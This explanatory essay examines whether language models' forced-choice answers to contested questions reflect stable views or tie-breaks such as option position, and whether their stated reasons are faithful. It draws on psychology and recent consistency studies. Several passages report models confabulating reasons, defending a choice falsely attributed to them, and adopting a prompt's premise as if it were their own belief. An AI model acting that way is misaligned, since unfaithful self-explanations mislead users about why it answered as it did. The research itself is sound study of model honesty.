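# Stable views, tie-breaks and self-explanation in language models' answers to contested questions

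## What separates a stable view from a tie-break

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one small piece at a time. People ask them contested questions, such as whether voting should be compulsory, on which informed people disagree and no agreed method settles the answer. To find out where a model stands, researchers often use a forced choice, in which the model must pick one of several listed options, none of them neutral.

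In an invented example, a model must say whether voting in national elections should be (A) compulsory or (B) voluntary, giving one letter and a reason. It answers A and gives the reason that compulsory voting makes a parliament accountable to the whole population, not only to people who would have voted anyway.

That is a respectable reason, but it doesn't show whether the model would still pick compulsory voting if the prompt had put it second or phrased the question a little differently. It also doesn't show whether the thought about parliaments influenced the answer. These two questions are easy to confuse because in ordinary conversation we take a good reason as a sign that the speaker really holds the view.

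A stable view is an answer that stays the same when the wording, option order and format change but the substance does not. Asking whether the state should fine non-voters changes the substance, so a different answer to that question is little evidence that the view is unstable. A tie-break is whatever else settles the choice when the model's preference between the options is weak or absent, such as an option's position in the list. A change of answer caused only by the position or label of the options is called an order effect, or position bias.

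The second question is whether the reason given for the answer is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that produced the answer. A reason that does not is a confabulation, a term that implies no intent to deceive. Stable views and tie-breaks can each come with either kind of reason, so there are four combinations.

| | The reason is faithful | The reason is a confabulation |
|---|---|---|
| Stable view | The model picks compulsory voting in every order and wording, and cites turnout. When the prompt stipulates equal turnout under both systems, the answer changes. | The model picks compulsory voting every time and cites turnout, but the answer stays put when the prompt stipulates equal turnout. Something else is holding it up. |
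| Tie-break | The model picks whichever option comes first, and writes that the two were close to even and that the order probably settled it. | The model picks whichever option comes first, and argues each time that this option is clearly better. |

The turnout test in the table is rough, since an answer that rests on two sufficient reasons will survive the loss of either one.

People readily give wrong explanations for views they hold firmly. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed people a filmed interview with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. Half saw him warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him rigid and distrustful of his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both films, but most viewers of the cold version found all three irritating. Those viewers insisted that these traits had made them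 like him less, and denied that their dislike had affected how they judged the traits. Their dislike was real, but they had cause and effect reversed.

In one case, a language model with a weak preference gave confident reasons for both sides. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked DeepSeek-V3 which of two chatbot replies was better. It chose B and described A as unhelpful and repetitive. The experimenter then calmly and falsely said that it had preferred A, and asked why. The model now chose A, which it praised as focused and clear, and called B confusing. This resembles the choice-blindness experiments, in which people defend a choice they never made. The case was an exception, since the model caught 99 of 100 such false attributions in the same pilot. But in Wu's larger test of fifteen models, models were more likely to accept a false attribution when their first preference had been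 weak, which is where one would expect reasons to be less connected to choices. The task was judging chat replies, so the rates may differ for questions like compulsory voting.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A model takes in the prompt as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a raw score for every token that could come next. This score is the logit. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

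p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text.

When only two answers are in serious contention, their probabilities at a given temperature T depend only on the gap between their logits. If A's logit is higher by d, the probability of A is 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)). If two models both lean towards A, one with a gap of 0.1 and the other with a gap of 3, then at temperature 1 the first answers A about 52% of the time and the second about 95%. At temperature 0.2, the figures are 62% and over 99.9%. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the highest-scoring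 token, and both models always answer A.

If someone repeats a prompt a hundred times at temperature zero and gets a hundred A's, they have learned only that the computation is repeatable, not that the model has a firm view. The hundred answers amount to one measurement. Even the repeatability is imperfect, because small rounding differences in the hardware can occasionally flip a near-tie.

Option order makes this worse. Suppose, for simplicity, that the content of the compulsory voting option adds 0.1 to its score and being listed first adds 0.5. Compulsory voting then leads by 0.6 when listed first and trails by 0.4 when listed second. At temperature zero, the model therefore always picks compulsory voting in the first order and always picks voluntary voting in the second. Results from either order alone would look like a stable view. At temperature 1, the same model would pick compulsory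 voting about 65% of the time when it is listed first and 40% when it is listed second. Repeated runs at temperature 1 would show that the choice was close, but only swapping the order would show that position affected it more than content did.

### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

In the voting example, the model wrote the letter before the reason, so the reason can't have influenced the letter. The reason may still be true, because the computation that favoured A could also have shaped the explanation. But when the model with the gap of 0.1 runs at temperature 1, the random draw lands on B in nearly half of all runs, and the model then writes a reason for B. Those runs differ from the others because of the draw, so a reason that presents the letter as the result of weighing arguments leaves out what decided it.

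Alternatively, the model can write out its reasoning before its final answer. This text is called a chain of thought, and many recent models produce one by default. Each token becomes input for the tokens that follow, so reasons written first can change the answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites earlier work in which written intermediate steps improved models' performance on reasoning tasks.

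A reason that could have influenced a model's answer may not have done so. The model may have nearly settled on A before writing any reasoning, and then write several paragraphs that lead to A. This is post-hoc rationalization, even though the reasoning appears before the answer. Wang also points to recent evidence that reasoning models often fail to mention factors they use, and may sometimes settle on an answer before writing much of the reasoning.

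Wang studies the use of language models to explain why humans decide as they do, but the central distinction applies here too. Predicting a choice, giving a sensible rationale for it and explaining it are three different achievements, and evidence for the first two does not establish the third. A system that predicted choices well and produced fluent rationales would pass any test of accuracy or plausibility, even if those rationales had no connection to the source of the choice. The problem is especially severe for contested questions, because people have been writing good arguments for both sides for decades and models train on that writing. If a model can make a decent case for either answer, its case for one is weak evidence of why it chose that answer.

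### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence that people confabulate in this way comes from the same article by Nisbett and Wilson. In what was presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People picked the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

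Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for their reasons often consult a ready-made theory about what causes what instead of looking inward. People cite a stocking's quality as the reason they preferred it, rather than its position, because only quality seems a plausible cause. On this account, people get their reasons right when the true cause happens to be obvious and plausible. The same worry applies to language models, since a model trained on a great deal of human explanation can supply the plausible cause whether or not that cause affected its answer.

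The experiment has drawn heavy criticism. The main objection is that people were probably not responding to position. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, credit this objection to Smith and Miller in 1978. Shoppers tend to look at the items one at a time from left to right. Suppose each shopper prefers the current pair whenever it is no worse than the last one. If the pairs are identical, the shopper will always end up choosing the rightmost. The shopper has compared quality all along, so "quality" is a fair report of how they decided, and position mattered only because it fixed the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks compare the shopper to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be strange to claim that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

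This is a good objection, and it rules out the simplest reading of the experiment. But the shoppers' reasons were still wrong, because no pair was better than the others, and the shoppers didn't report the rule either. According to a commentary published alongside Newell and Shanks, this may be because the set-up practically invites confabulation. Nothing distinguished the pairs, so any reason a shopper gave for one being better had to be false. The commentary's conclusion is that the experiment tests introspection in the worst possible conditions, like testing colour vision in the dark, and reveals little about cases where people have real reasons.

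Later work gives that conclusion some support. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson, Kober and Crockett ran five studies in which people made choices and then described how they had made them. They compared these descriptions with the actual process, which they recovered from the choices using a computational model. Accuracy varied a lot between people, but it was often high and exceeded that of informed outside observers. The wider claim is still disputed. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences, while *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

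The commentary extends the warning to hard cases, in which there may be good grounds on each side but they do not readily determine the best course. Contested questions fit this description. If confabulation is most likely when reasons don't settle the choice, it is likely to occur when a language model is forced to choose an answer to a contested question and explain it. The model's self-explanations may be much better on questions that reasons do settle.

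The objection about sequential comparison applies to models too. Most current language models process text from left to right, so they process the second option with the first already in context. An order effect could come from this kind of comparison rather than a crude bonus for the first position. But an experimenter can ask a model the same question again in the other order, with no memory of the first time, which is impossible with a shopper. If the model's answer in one order is that compulsory voting is clearly better, and in the other that voluntary voting is, at least one of those claims is false as an account of its preferences, whatever comparison rule it used.

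### Picking and choosing

An arbitrary answer can still be a sensible one. In *Picking and Choosing*, also from 1977, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish two ways of selecting. People choose when they decide on the basis of reasons, and pick when they are strictly indifferent between the alternatives. A shopper in front of a row of identical soup cans picks one, and anyone who insisted on choosing instead would find modern life much harder. In a later account, Ullmann-Margalit used the example of a bowl of identical candies from which you may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. You have no preference among the candies, but it is still sensible to take one.

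A forced choice can put a model in much the same position as a person taking one of several identical candies. The model must answer with a letter, and if its preference is close to even, choosing A because it came first is no worse than taking the nearest candy. The person goes wrong only if, when asked why they took that one, they say it looked fresher, when the true answer is that the candies were all the same and they just took one.

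The comparison with identical candies is inexact, because compulsory and voluntary voting differ in ways that matter to millions of people, and there are real reasons on both sides. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser allowed for picking beyond strict indifference, for instance when somebody could compare hotels in detail but sensibly saves the effort and books one. A model that picks on a contested question is closer to the hotel guest, since reasons were available and did not settle the matter. This is also why a false reason does more damage here than a false claim that one candy looked fresher. A reader who sees "compulsory, because parliaments should answer to everyone" may well conclude that the model weighed both sides and found one stronger, and give the answer more credence than a pick deserves.

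## Asking the same contested question in different ways

One way to test whether a model holds a stable view or is just picking an answer is to ask the same question repeatedly, varying the wording, format or setting in ways that shouldn't matter, and count how often the answer changes. If a model backs compulsory voting in all twenty versions of a question, the phrasing probably isn't driving its choice, but if it backs compulsory voting in eleven and voluntary voting in nine, it probably has no stable view.

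At any temperature above zero, some answers change even when the prompt doesn't, so researchers have to measure this background rate before attributing a change to the new wording. They also have to judge whether two versions of a question have the same substance, which is easy when the only change is a synonym but harder when the rewording is more extensive. The models in the studies below date from 2023 to 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones.

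### Paraphrases, translations and related questions

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) ran an early broad test of consistency in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, using about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. GPT-4 wrote the questions and labelled each topic as controversial or not. The test covered four kinds of consistency. For example, a model should give the same answer when asked in different words whether euthanasia is morally acceptable. That answer should fit its answers to related questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal. The model should also take the same position whether it picks an answer from a list or writes freely, and whether it is asked in English, Chinese, German or Japanese.

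Large models did fairly well on all four counts. They were at least as consistent as the 165 people who answered some of the same questions. Both the chat models and the people changed their answers more on euthanasia and religious freedom than on women's rights or income inequality. Across the whole set, models were less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

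Some of that inconsistency may be reasonable. Someone can think euthanasia is wrong and still want it to be legal. For this reason, Moore and colleagues expected answers to agree less across related questions than across paraphrases of the same question.

Their measure also needs careful reading, because it compares probabilities and not final answers. For two versions of a question, with answer probabilities P and Q, it is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

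JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The result is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when the model switches from certainty in one option to certainty in the other. Suppose a model gives compulsory voting a probability of 51% in one phrasing and 49% in the next. At temperature zero its answer flips, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. A model that gives both options 50% in every phrasing has a divergence of 0, although it has no preference. Low divergence therefore shows that a model's leaning changes little between phrasings, but it is weak evidence of how strong that leaning is.

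Surprisingly, base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants, were more consistent than chat models. The base version of Llama 3 was about 60% more consistent within topics than its chat version. This may be because a base model spreads its probability more evenly between the options, which would make its answers consistent without reflecting a view.

### Reversed scales and changed roles

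Changing a survey's format can shift models' answers considerably. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from international opinion polls to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They varied whether the number 1 meant "very important" or "not at all important", and whether the models had to reply with the number alone or with the full text of the option. These changes don't alter the meaning of the question, but they often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation between the answers of people in fifteen countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

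The comparison with countries makes the shifts look larger than they are. A national figure pools the answers of many people, so countries differ less than individuals do, and 0.114 is only about a third of one step on a four-point scale. Some of the shifts may also be mistakes, in which a model replies "2" with the scale reversed, rather than changes of opinion. Such mistakes are just as misleading to anyone who infers a model's opinion from a single format.

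For a hiring task, Khan and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters into 600 pairs expressing opposite cultural values. The pairs covered six contrasts, such as individualism versus collectivism, and the five models were asked which letter they preferred. Changing the rating scale from four points to five or six produced small but statistically significant shifts on five of the six contrasts. The five-point scale also adds a neutral midpoint, which alone made an apparent preference disappear in a separate experiment. Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach produced larger shifts, but only on three contrasts.

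The researchers chose those three roles because they shouldn't affect how someone judges a letter's quality. That is debatable, since a coach may look for promise while a manager looks for a safe hire. Judging cover letters is also very different from answering contested questions, so the poll questions are the better guide here.

### The same dilemma told differently

The largest of these studies on moral judgment uses posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a dispute and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had the model Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 2,939 of these posts in eleven ways each. Four other models then made 129,156 judgments of the rewritten posts. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

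| Change to the post | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Surface edit, such as a sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Retelling outside the forum's style, in the first or third person | 24.3% |

To estimate how often verdicts change by chance, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original post three times. In 8.3% of cases on average, the three verdicts were not all the same, so surface edits seem to change verdicts no more often than chance does. I think 8.3% is a generous allowance for chance, however, because one odd verdict out of three counts as disagreement. GPT-4.1 gave differing verdicts on only 3.9% of the original posts but changed 7.3% of its verdicts after surface edits, so trivial details probably had some effect on it.

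Retelling the story from another point of view clearly affected the verdicts more than surface edits did. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdicts stayed the same under every surface edit but flipped when the point of view changed. This helps to reconcile the study with the earlier finding that models are fairly consistent. Paraphrases resemble surface edits, which had little effect in either study, while larger changes in presentation have more.

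Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict, but the rewrites may still have changed the substance. The first-person version kept the original first-person narrator, dropped the forum's language and ended by asking "Am I at fault?" It changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. A person can be at fault without being an asshole, so some of the changed verdicts may be correct answers to a slightly different question. In the third-person version, the model is also no longer judging the person who seems to be asking. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that their rewrites can subtly change how much agency, intent or social distance a story implies, and that these can matter morally.

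The persuasive cues raise the same doubt more strongly, since they add information. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of his question, three of the four blamed him. Someone who declares his innocence may seem less considerate than someone who asks about it, so the change isn't absurd, but it gives a lot of weight to one sentence when the events are the same.

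Verdicts that blamed nobody flipped most often, 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. The exact figures may be unreliable. Another passage in the paper gives 30.2% for no-blame verdicts, and the rates for the four kinds of verdict are too high to fit the overall flip rate of 12.4%. In both passages, though, no-blame verdicts are the least stable.

We would expect this if these were close calls, which a small change can reverse. The repeated runs fit that explanation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave each model the same 200 posts fifteen times, with no change in wording, and scored the spread of verdicts from 0 (all the same) to 1 (evenly spread over the five categories). Their statistical model predicted that a rewrite would flip 15% to 25% of verdicts at a score of 0.05, and 35% to 55% at a score of 0.4.

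### When asking for reasons changes the answer

Asking a model to explain why it chose an option changes the prompt. Even when the model gives its reason after its answer, the instruction to explain comes before both and can influence them.

In the hiring task, Khan and colleagues asked for a rating alone in one condition and for a rationale followed by a rating in the other. The ratings shifted significantly on three of the six contrasts. The effect was largest for letters that differed in long-term or short-term orientation.

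The moral-dilemma study comes closer to contested questions. It isolates the effect of order, because both of its prompts asked for a verdict and an explanation and differed only in which came first. Putting the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts. The rate was 13% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 30% for Qwen 2.5. Across the wider sample, 20.5% of verdicts blamed everyone or no one when the explanation came first, compared with 15.2% when the verdict came first.

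van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that such changes of procedure matter more than any change to the story. Their numbers don't quite establish this. They tested the procedures on 100 original posts, chosen so that each kind of verdict was equally common. In the full set more than half of verdicts blamed the other party, and those are the stable ones. The smaller sample therefore contains far more fragile cases, which inflates its flip rates by comparison. The effect of order is probably real, but its size relative to the retellings is uncertain.

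In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models to choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100. The researchers requested the choice alone, the choice with a one-sentence explanation, or the choice with a brief mathematical justification. Asking for a short explanation usually moved conversational models towards the option with the higher expected payoff, and asking for a mathematical one often moved them part of the way back. More than half of the reasoning models, which are built to reason at length, chose much the same way under all three requests. These included GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1.

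Models may be less steady on compulsory voting than on gambles. A gamble has an expected payoff, and a model that calculates it correctly will reach the same answer however it has to present the result. No such calculation settles who was wrong in a family quarrel. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran four reasoning models on their dilemmas, 19.4% of verdicts still flipped, and the models tended to deliberate at length in the cases where their verdicts were least stable. Ge and colleagues also didn't separate explaining before the choice from explaining after it, so their results can't show whether the written reasons produced the steadiness or the request alone was enough.

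If a model picks A when asked for a letter and B when asked to explain itself first, its explanation is for B and can't be the reason it picked A.

### Prompts that assume an answer

People often ask for the case for one side without asking which side is right. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests how models respond to such requests, using about 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from the sections on criticism and controversy in Wikipedia articles. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes that they are a necessary stage of development. A consistent model has to reject at least one of these premises or give a balanced answer to both.

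A second model scored each pair of replies from −2 for complete disagreement to 2 for complete agreement, and Gupta and colleagues rescaled the average to run from 0 to 100. Scores ranged from 7.4 for a base model to 68.8 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The other recent Claude models scored close to Haiku, while GPT-4o scored 24.6 and GPT-5 scored 26.4. Pairs written to agree completely averaged 81.5 from the scoring model and 99 from human raters, so the best models are closer to the highest practical score than they appear.

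Extra reasoning helped some models but not others. The larger Qwen3 model scored 42.9 in its ordinary version and 57.4 in its thinking version, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 68 either way. Models also tended to be more consistent on widely known issues than on obscure ones.

A low score may mean that the model has no stable view about sweatshops and adopts whichever one the prompt supplies. It may also mean that the model has a view but doesn't express it, because it treats "explain why you believe" as a request to write the case for that side. Since the prompts are about what the model itself believes, a reply that simply goes along with them is at least misleading. In either case, a well-argued paragraph in favour of one side is poor evidence that the model would pick that side if asked neutrally.

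### Arguments and documents in the prompt

Chatbots increasingly search the web before they answer, so their opinions may depend on what they find. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested how much such material affects models' answers. They took 107 disputed issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, rephrased each question neutrally, and added arguments written by people. Some prompts contained arguments for only one side, some had three for one side and one for the other, and some had equal numbers. They tested five models on all the issues and four more on the ten issues where the first five disagreed most.

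Many answers looked firm when the prompt included no arguments, with at least 95% of replies taking the same side in 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue. But Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal in 97.2% of replies when given only arguments against it.

The prompt now has different content, so this kind of change isn't a failure of consistency in the earlier sense. A good argument should move a person with no settled opinion about statues more than a person who starts out nearly certain. An argument that shifts the logit by 2 takes an even split to 88%, but it lowers an opposing view held at 95% only to 72%. So a model can change its answer on one issue and keep it on another while giving the argument the same weight.

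For such a change to be reasonable, the argument should add something the model hadn't already considered, and the size and direction of the change should fit what was added. Some results fail this test badly. Given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law every time. Including one argument for the law cut its opposition to 6.7%, although the opposing arguments still outnumbered it. That is hard to describe as weighing evidence unless the model strongly favoured the law to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2% more favourable to a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against one.

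It is also doubtful that the models' answers shifted because the arguments were new to them. The arguments on a public debating website are mostly familiar, and many were probably in the models' training data. A model may instead treat the documents as the material it is supposed to answer from, which would make its reply closer to a summary than to an opinion. Triedman and Shmatikov do not judge whether it is good for a model's answers to shift, and say that this depends on the issue and the user's beliefs.

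In *Do Words Reflect Beliefs?*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) gave 12 mostly small models 19 economic statements from the Political Compass test, a popular online quiz. They then repeated each statement with an argument for or against it. They called an answer a true belief if it stayed the same and pretending if it changed.

The paper reports that up to 95% of responses remained consistent under challenge. This figure comes from comparing a model's ordinary answers with its answers when told to play a left-leaning or right-leaning person. A topic counted as consistent if the model showed a firm belief on one side in at least one of these conditions and never showed one on the other side. The ordinary answers alone look much less steady, as left-leaning models changed about 52% of them when presented with an argument, and right-leaning models changed about 42%.

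"Pretending" is also a strong word for changing one's answer after hearing an argument. But many of the arguments in this study were rhetorical questions, such as how anyone could put profit ahead of people in need. These contain hardly any information, so it is fair to count a changed answer after one of them as a sign of a weak view. Kabir and colleagues also put the same statement to a model several times and grouped the replies by meaning. The more the meanings varied, the more likely the model was to change its answer after hearing an argument. As a predictor, this measure scored 0.78 at best, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the moral dilemmas, too, the answers that varied on their own were the easiest to change.

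### When neutrality is the consistent answer

An answer that stays the same across versions of a question can also mislead. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer every political question with a short survey of both sides. The model will give much the same reply about compulsory voting in any wording, any order and probably any language. Training has fixed a way of answering, though it will look as if the model weighed the question and found the sides evenly matched. The model may still lean heavily to one side whenever the format forces it to choose.

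A model can score as consistent on VAL-Bench without taking a side. Steady neutrality counts as consistent, and a model gets full marks for refusing both prompts in a pair and a middle score for refusing only one. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the top scorer, refused both prompts in 15.1% of pairs and one prompt in another 30.4%. Refusals don't explain its whole lead, since its pairs without a refusal still average about 71. But some of those pairs include replies that the model lacked the information to answer, so even this figure doesn't measure only its views.

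Claude Opus 4 provides the clearest evidence that neutrality can depend on the form of a prompt. When Triedman and Shmatikov asked it for a position without giving any arguments, it refused in 83.3% of replies on gun control and 37.8% on legal abortion. They suspect that its developer, Anthropic, trained it to do this. When the prompt contained arguments, the refusals disappeared, even if each side had the same number. A balanced set of arguments gives a model no better reason to take a side, so if Opus 4 had refused because it judged the issue too close or too sensitive to call, it should have kept refusing.

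Something similar happened with the moral dilemmas. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the instructions and gave the models only the post, 21.0% of replies contained no clear verdict, and the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Most replies offered sympathy and practical advice instead. The exact drop is uncertain because free-form advice is hard to sort into verdicts, and human raters agreed with each other only 66.1% of the time. But a drop this large suggests that the models were ready to judge largely because they were told to. Someone who saw only one of the two sets of replies would think the models either consistently gentle or rather stern.

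## Measuring how close a forced choice was

When a small change of wording flips a model's answer, the choice was probably close. Asking the question twice, with the options in opposite orders, gives a rough measure of how close it was and what tipped it, which the flip alone doesn't show.

### The algebra of a tie-break

The earlier voting example, in which content added 0.1 to an option's score and the first slot added 0.5, is one case of a general formula. If content gives option X a lead of d logits over option Y, and the first slot adds a bonus of b, then at temperature 1 the probabilities of choosing X are

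P(X when listed first) = s(d + b)

P(X when listed second) = s(d − b)

where s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, the same two-option formula as before. With a bonus of 1.5, a model that barely prefers X and a model that strongly prefers it behave like this:

| Content gap | X listed first | X listed second | Average | At temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.53 | Always the first option |
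| d = 4 | 0.996 | 0.92 | 0.96 | Always X |

At temperature zero, the first model behaves like the one in the voting example, and someone who always listed X first couldn't distinguish the first model from the second.

The same calculation in reverse gives the content gap d and the bonus b from the two orders' probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal the lead that produced it. Half the sum of the log-odds for the two orders is d, and half their difference is b. For probabilities of 0.85 and 0.21, the log-odds are about 1.73 and −1.32, so d is about 0.2 and b is about 1.5.

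Many researchers average the two probabilities instead, which is simpler but understates strong preferences when position matters a lot. A model with d = 1.4 and b = 6 would pick X 80% of the time if position had no effect. With the position bonus, it picks X 99.9% of the time when X comes first and 1% when it comes second. The average is 50.5%, which makes the model look almost indifferent. So if a model picks the first option in both orders, its preference is smaller than its position bonus, but it may still have a preference.

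Researchers can read the logits of open-weight models directly. With most closed models, they have to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, which works well only near a tie. A model with a logit lead of 3 gives the same answer twenty times out of twenty in about 38% of trials, and a model with a lead of 8 does so nearly always. Researchers who get twenty identical answers can therefore rule out a coin flip, but they can't tell whether the preference is clear or overwhelming.

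### Does "always A" mean indifference?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. A few of these outcomes, like the property rights, raise contested questions, but many are ordinary matters of taste or self-interest. In most experiments the researchers put each question ten times in each order, at temperature 1, and pooled the answers. They then fitted a utility model, which gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a spread σ² and predicts that a model chooses x over y with probability

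P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which, like the logistic function above, turns a difference in utility into a probability. The choice is more predictable when the difference in mean utility is large relative to the spread.

Some models kept picking the same letter whatever it stood for. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It took the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. On pairs where neither option clearly won, GPT-4o tended to favour "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

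Mazeika and colleagues infer that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always picking "A" when the prompt allows only a letter. On this account, the model's preferences for $10,000 and against $1,000 are real, and it has no strong opinion at $3,000. Pooling answers from both orders of the options turns "always A" into an even split, which they consider the correct record of the model's preference. As support, they show that utility models fitted to pooled answers predict held-out choices markedly better than those fitted without pooling.

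That improvement is good evidence that a usable preference lies under the order effect, but weaker evidence of indifference. If the first slot carried a fixed bonus that expressed nothing, pooling would still cancel most of it and the fit would still improve. A fixed bonus also explains the car example. As the money rises from $1,000 to $10,000, the preference based on content shifts from the car to the money, and somewhere in between it is weaker than the bonus, so the model picks whichever option comes first.

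The width of that middle stretch would help show whether GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and the money. If it were exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should prefer $3,500 to the car. Suppose it answered "A" in both orders at $2,000 and at $6,000. It could hardly be indifferent between the car and each of those sums, since it would surely prefer $6,000 to $2,000. The example covers only three sums, so it doesn't settle the question.

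On a question like compulsory voting, a model may rate one side considerably stronger and still appear indifferent, because the forced-choice format hides any lean smaller than the model's position bonus.

### Identical portfolios and nearly equal ones

The most precise measurements come from investment choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns vary. A model might have to choose between a 5% return with a 10% deviation and a 12% return with a 20% deviation, answering with one letter and no reasoning. Neither answer is correct, because the choice depends on one's appetite for risk, but these aren't contested moral or political questions.

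For seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the logits, reversed the options and used the half-difference described above to remove the effect of position. All twelve models favoured a portfolio that was better on both counts, and all were averse to risk. Their choices were also largely transitive, meaning that a model that preferred P to Q and Q to R also preferred P to R. This held in 96% to 100% of tests for eleven of the models and in 86% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

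They then put the same portfolio in both slots. Because the options were identical, each letter should get half the probability. For nine of the twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one letter got more than 95% of it on average. The shoppers in the stockings experiment also chose between identical items, but they could say they were comparing them as they went along. That explanation doesn't work here, because neither portfolio's number could be higher than the other's.

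Buchanan and Foster say in their main text that models choose by position only when the portfolios are identical, so the choice makes no difference. Their appendix contradicts this. It reports how often the seven open-weight models chose the same slot in both orders, for three kinds of pair, with 1,260 pairs of each kind.

| Kind of pair | Average content gap | Same slot in both orders |
|---|---|---|
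| One portfolio better on both return and risk | 6.1 | 0% |
| Higher return against lower risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| Equal according to the fitted utility | 1.8 | 42% |

So position also decided real trade-offs, and did so more often when the options were closer. The simple model predicts this, because position can reverse a choice only when the content gap is smaller than the bonus.

The pairs that were equal according to the fitted utility function still had an average content gap of 1.8, enough for a preference of about 86% to 14%. A utility function fitted to hundreds of choices can describe a model's ranking well but still be unreliable for identifying which choices were ties.

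The simple model wrongly assumes that the bonus is constant. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, being listed first was worth about 1.4 logits on average across ordinary trade-offs, but the reported probabilities imply a bonus of more than 7 when both slots held the same portfolio. Six of the seven open-weight models show a larger bonus for identical portfolios, though these conversions to logits are rough because they start from averages. Position seems to matter more when the options don't differ, as we would expect if models handle ties by picking a fixed letter. This supports Mazeika and colleagues' reading better than their own comparison of fits does. But a model can easily recognize that two portfolios are identical, so the result may not carry over to contested questions, where the two sides always differ.

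When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the position bias grew in all four. Dividing the position bonus by the effect of one extra percentage point of return expresses the bias in units of return. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the first slot was worth about 4.5 points of expected return without reasoning and about 14 with it. In one of the Qwen models, the advantage moved from the first slot to the second. Larger models may do better, but these results give no reason to assume that reasoning before choosing removes the bias.

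The strength of a preference also depended on things that shouldn't affect it. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others often changed the gap between the original two. The gap shifted most in Gemma 4, by about 2.7 logits, which is enough to turn an even split into 94% to 6%. Printing the options as a compact table hardly changed Gemma 4's estimated risk aversion, but it cut the small Llama model's to a sixtieth of its former value. By comparison, the estimates for the twelve models under the standard wording differ by a factor of less than four. For some models, then, a measured gap applies only to one pair of options in one particular prompt, and the ranking of the options is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps between them.

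### When the model may decline to choose

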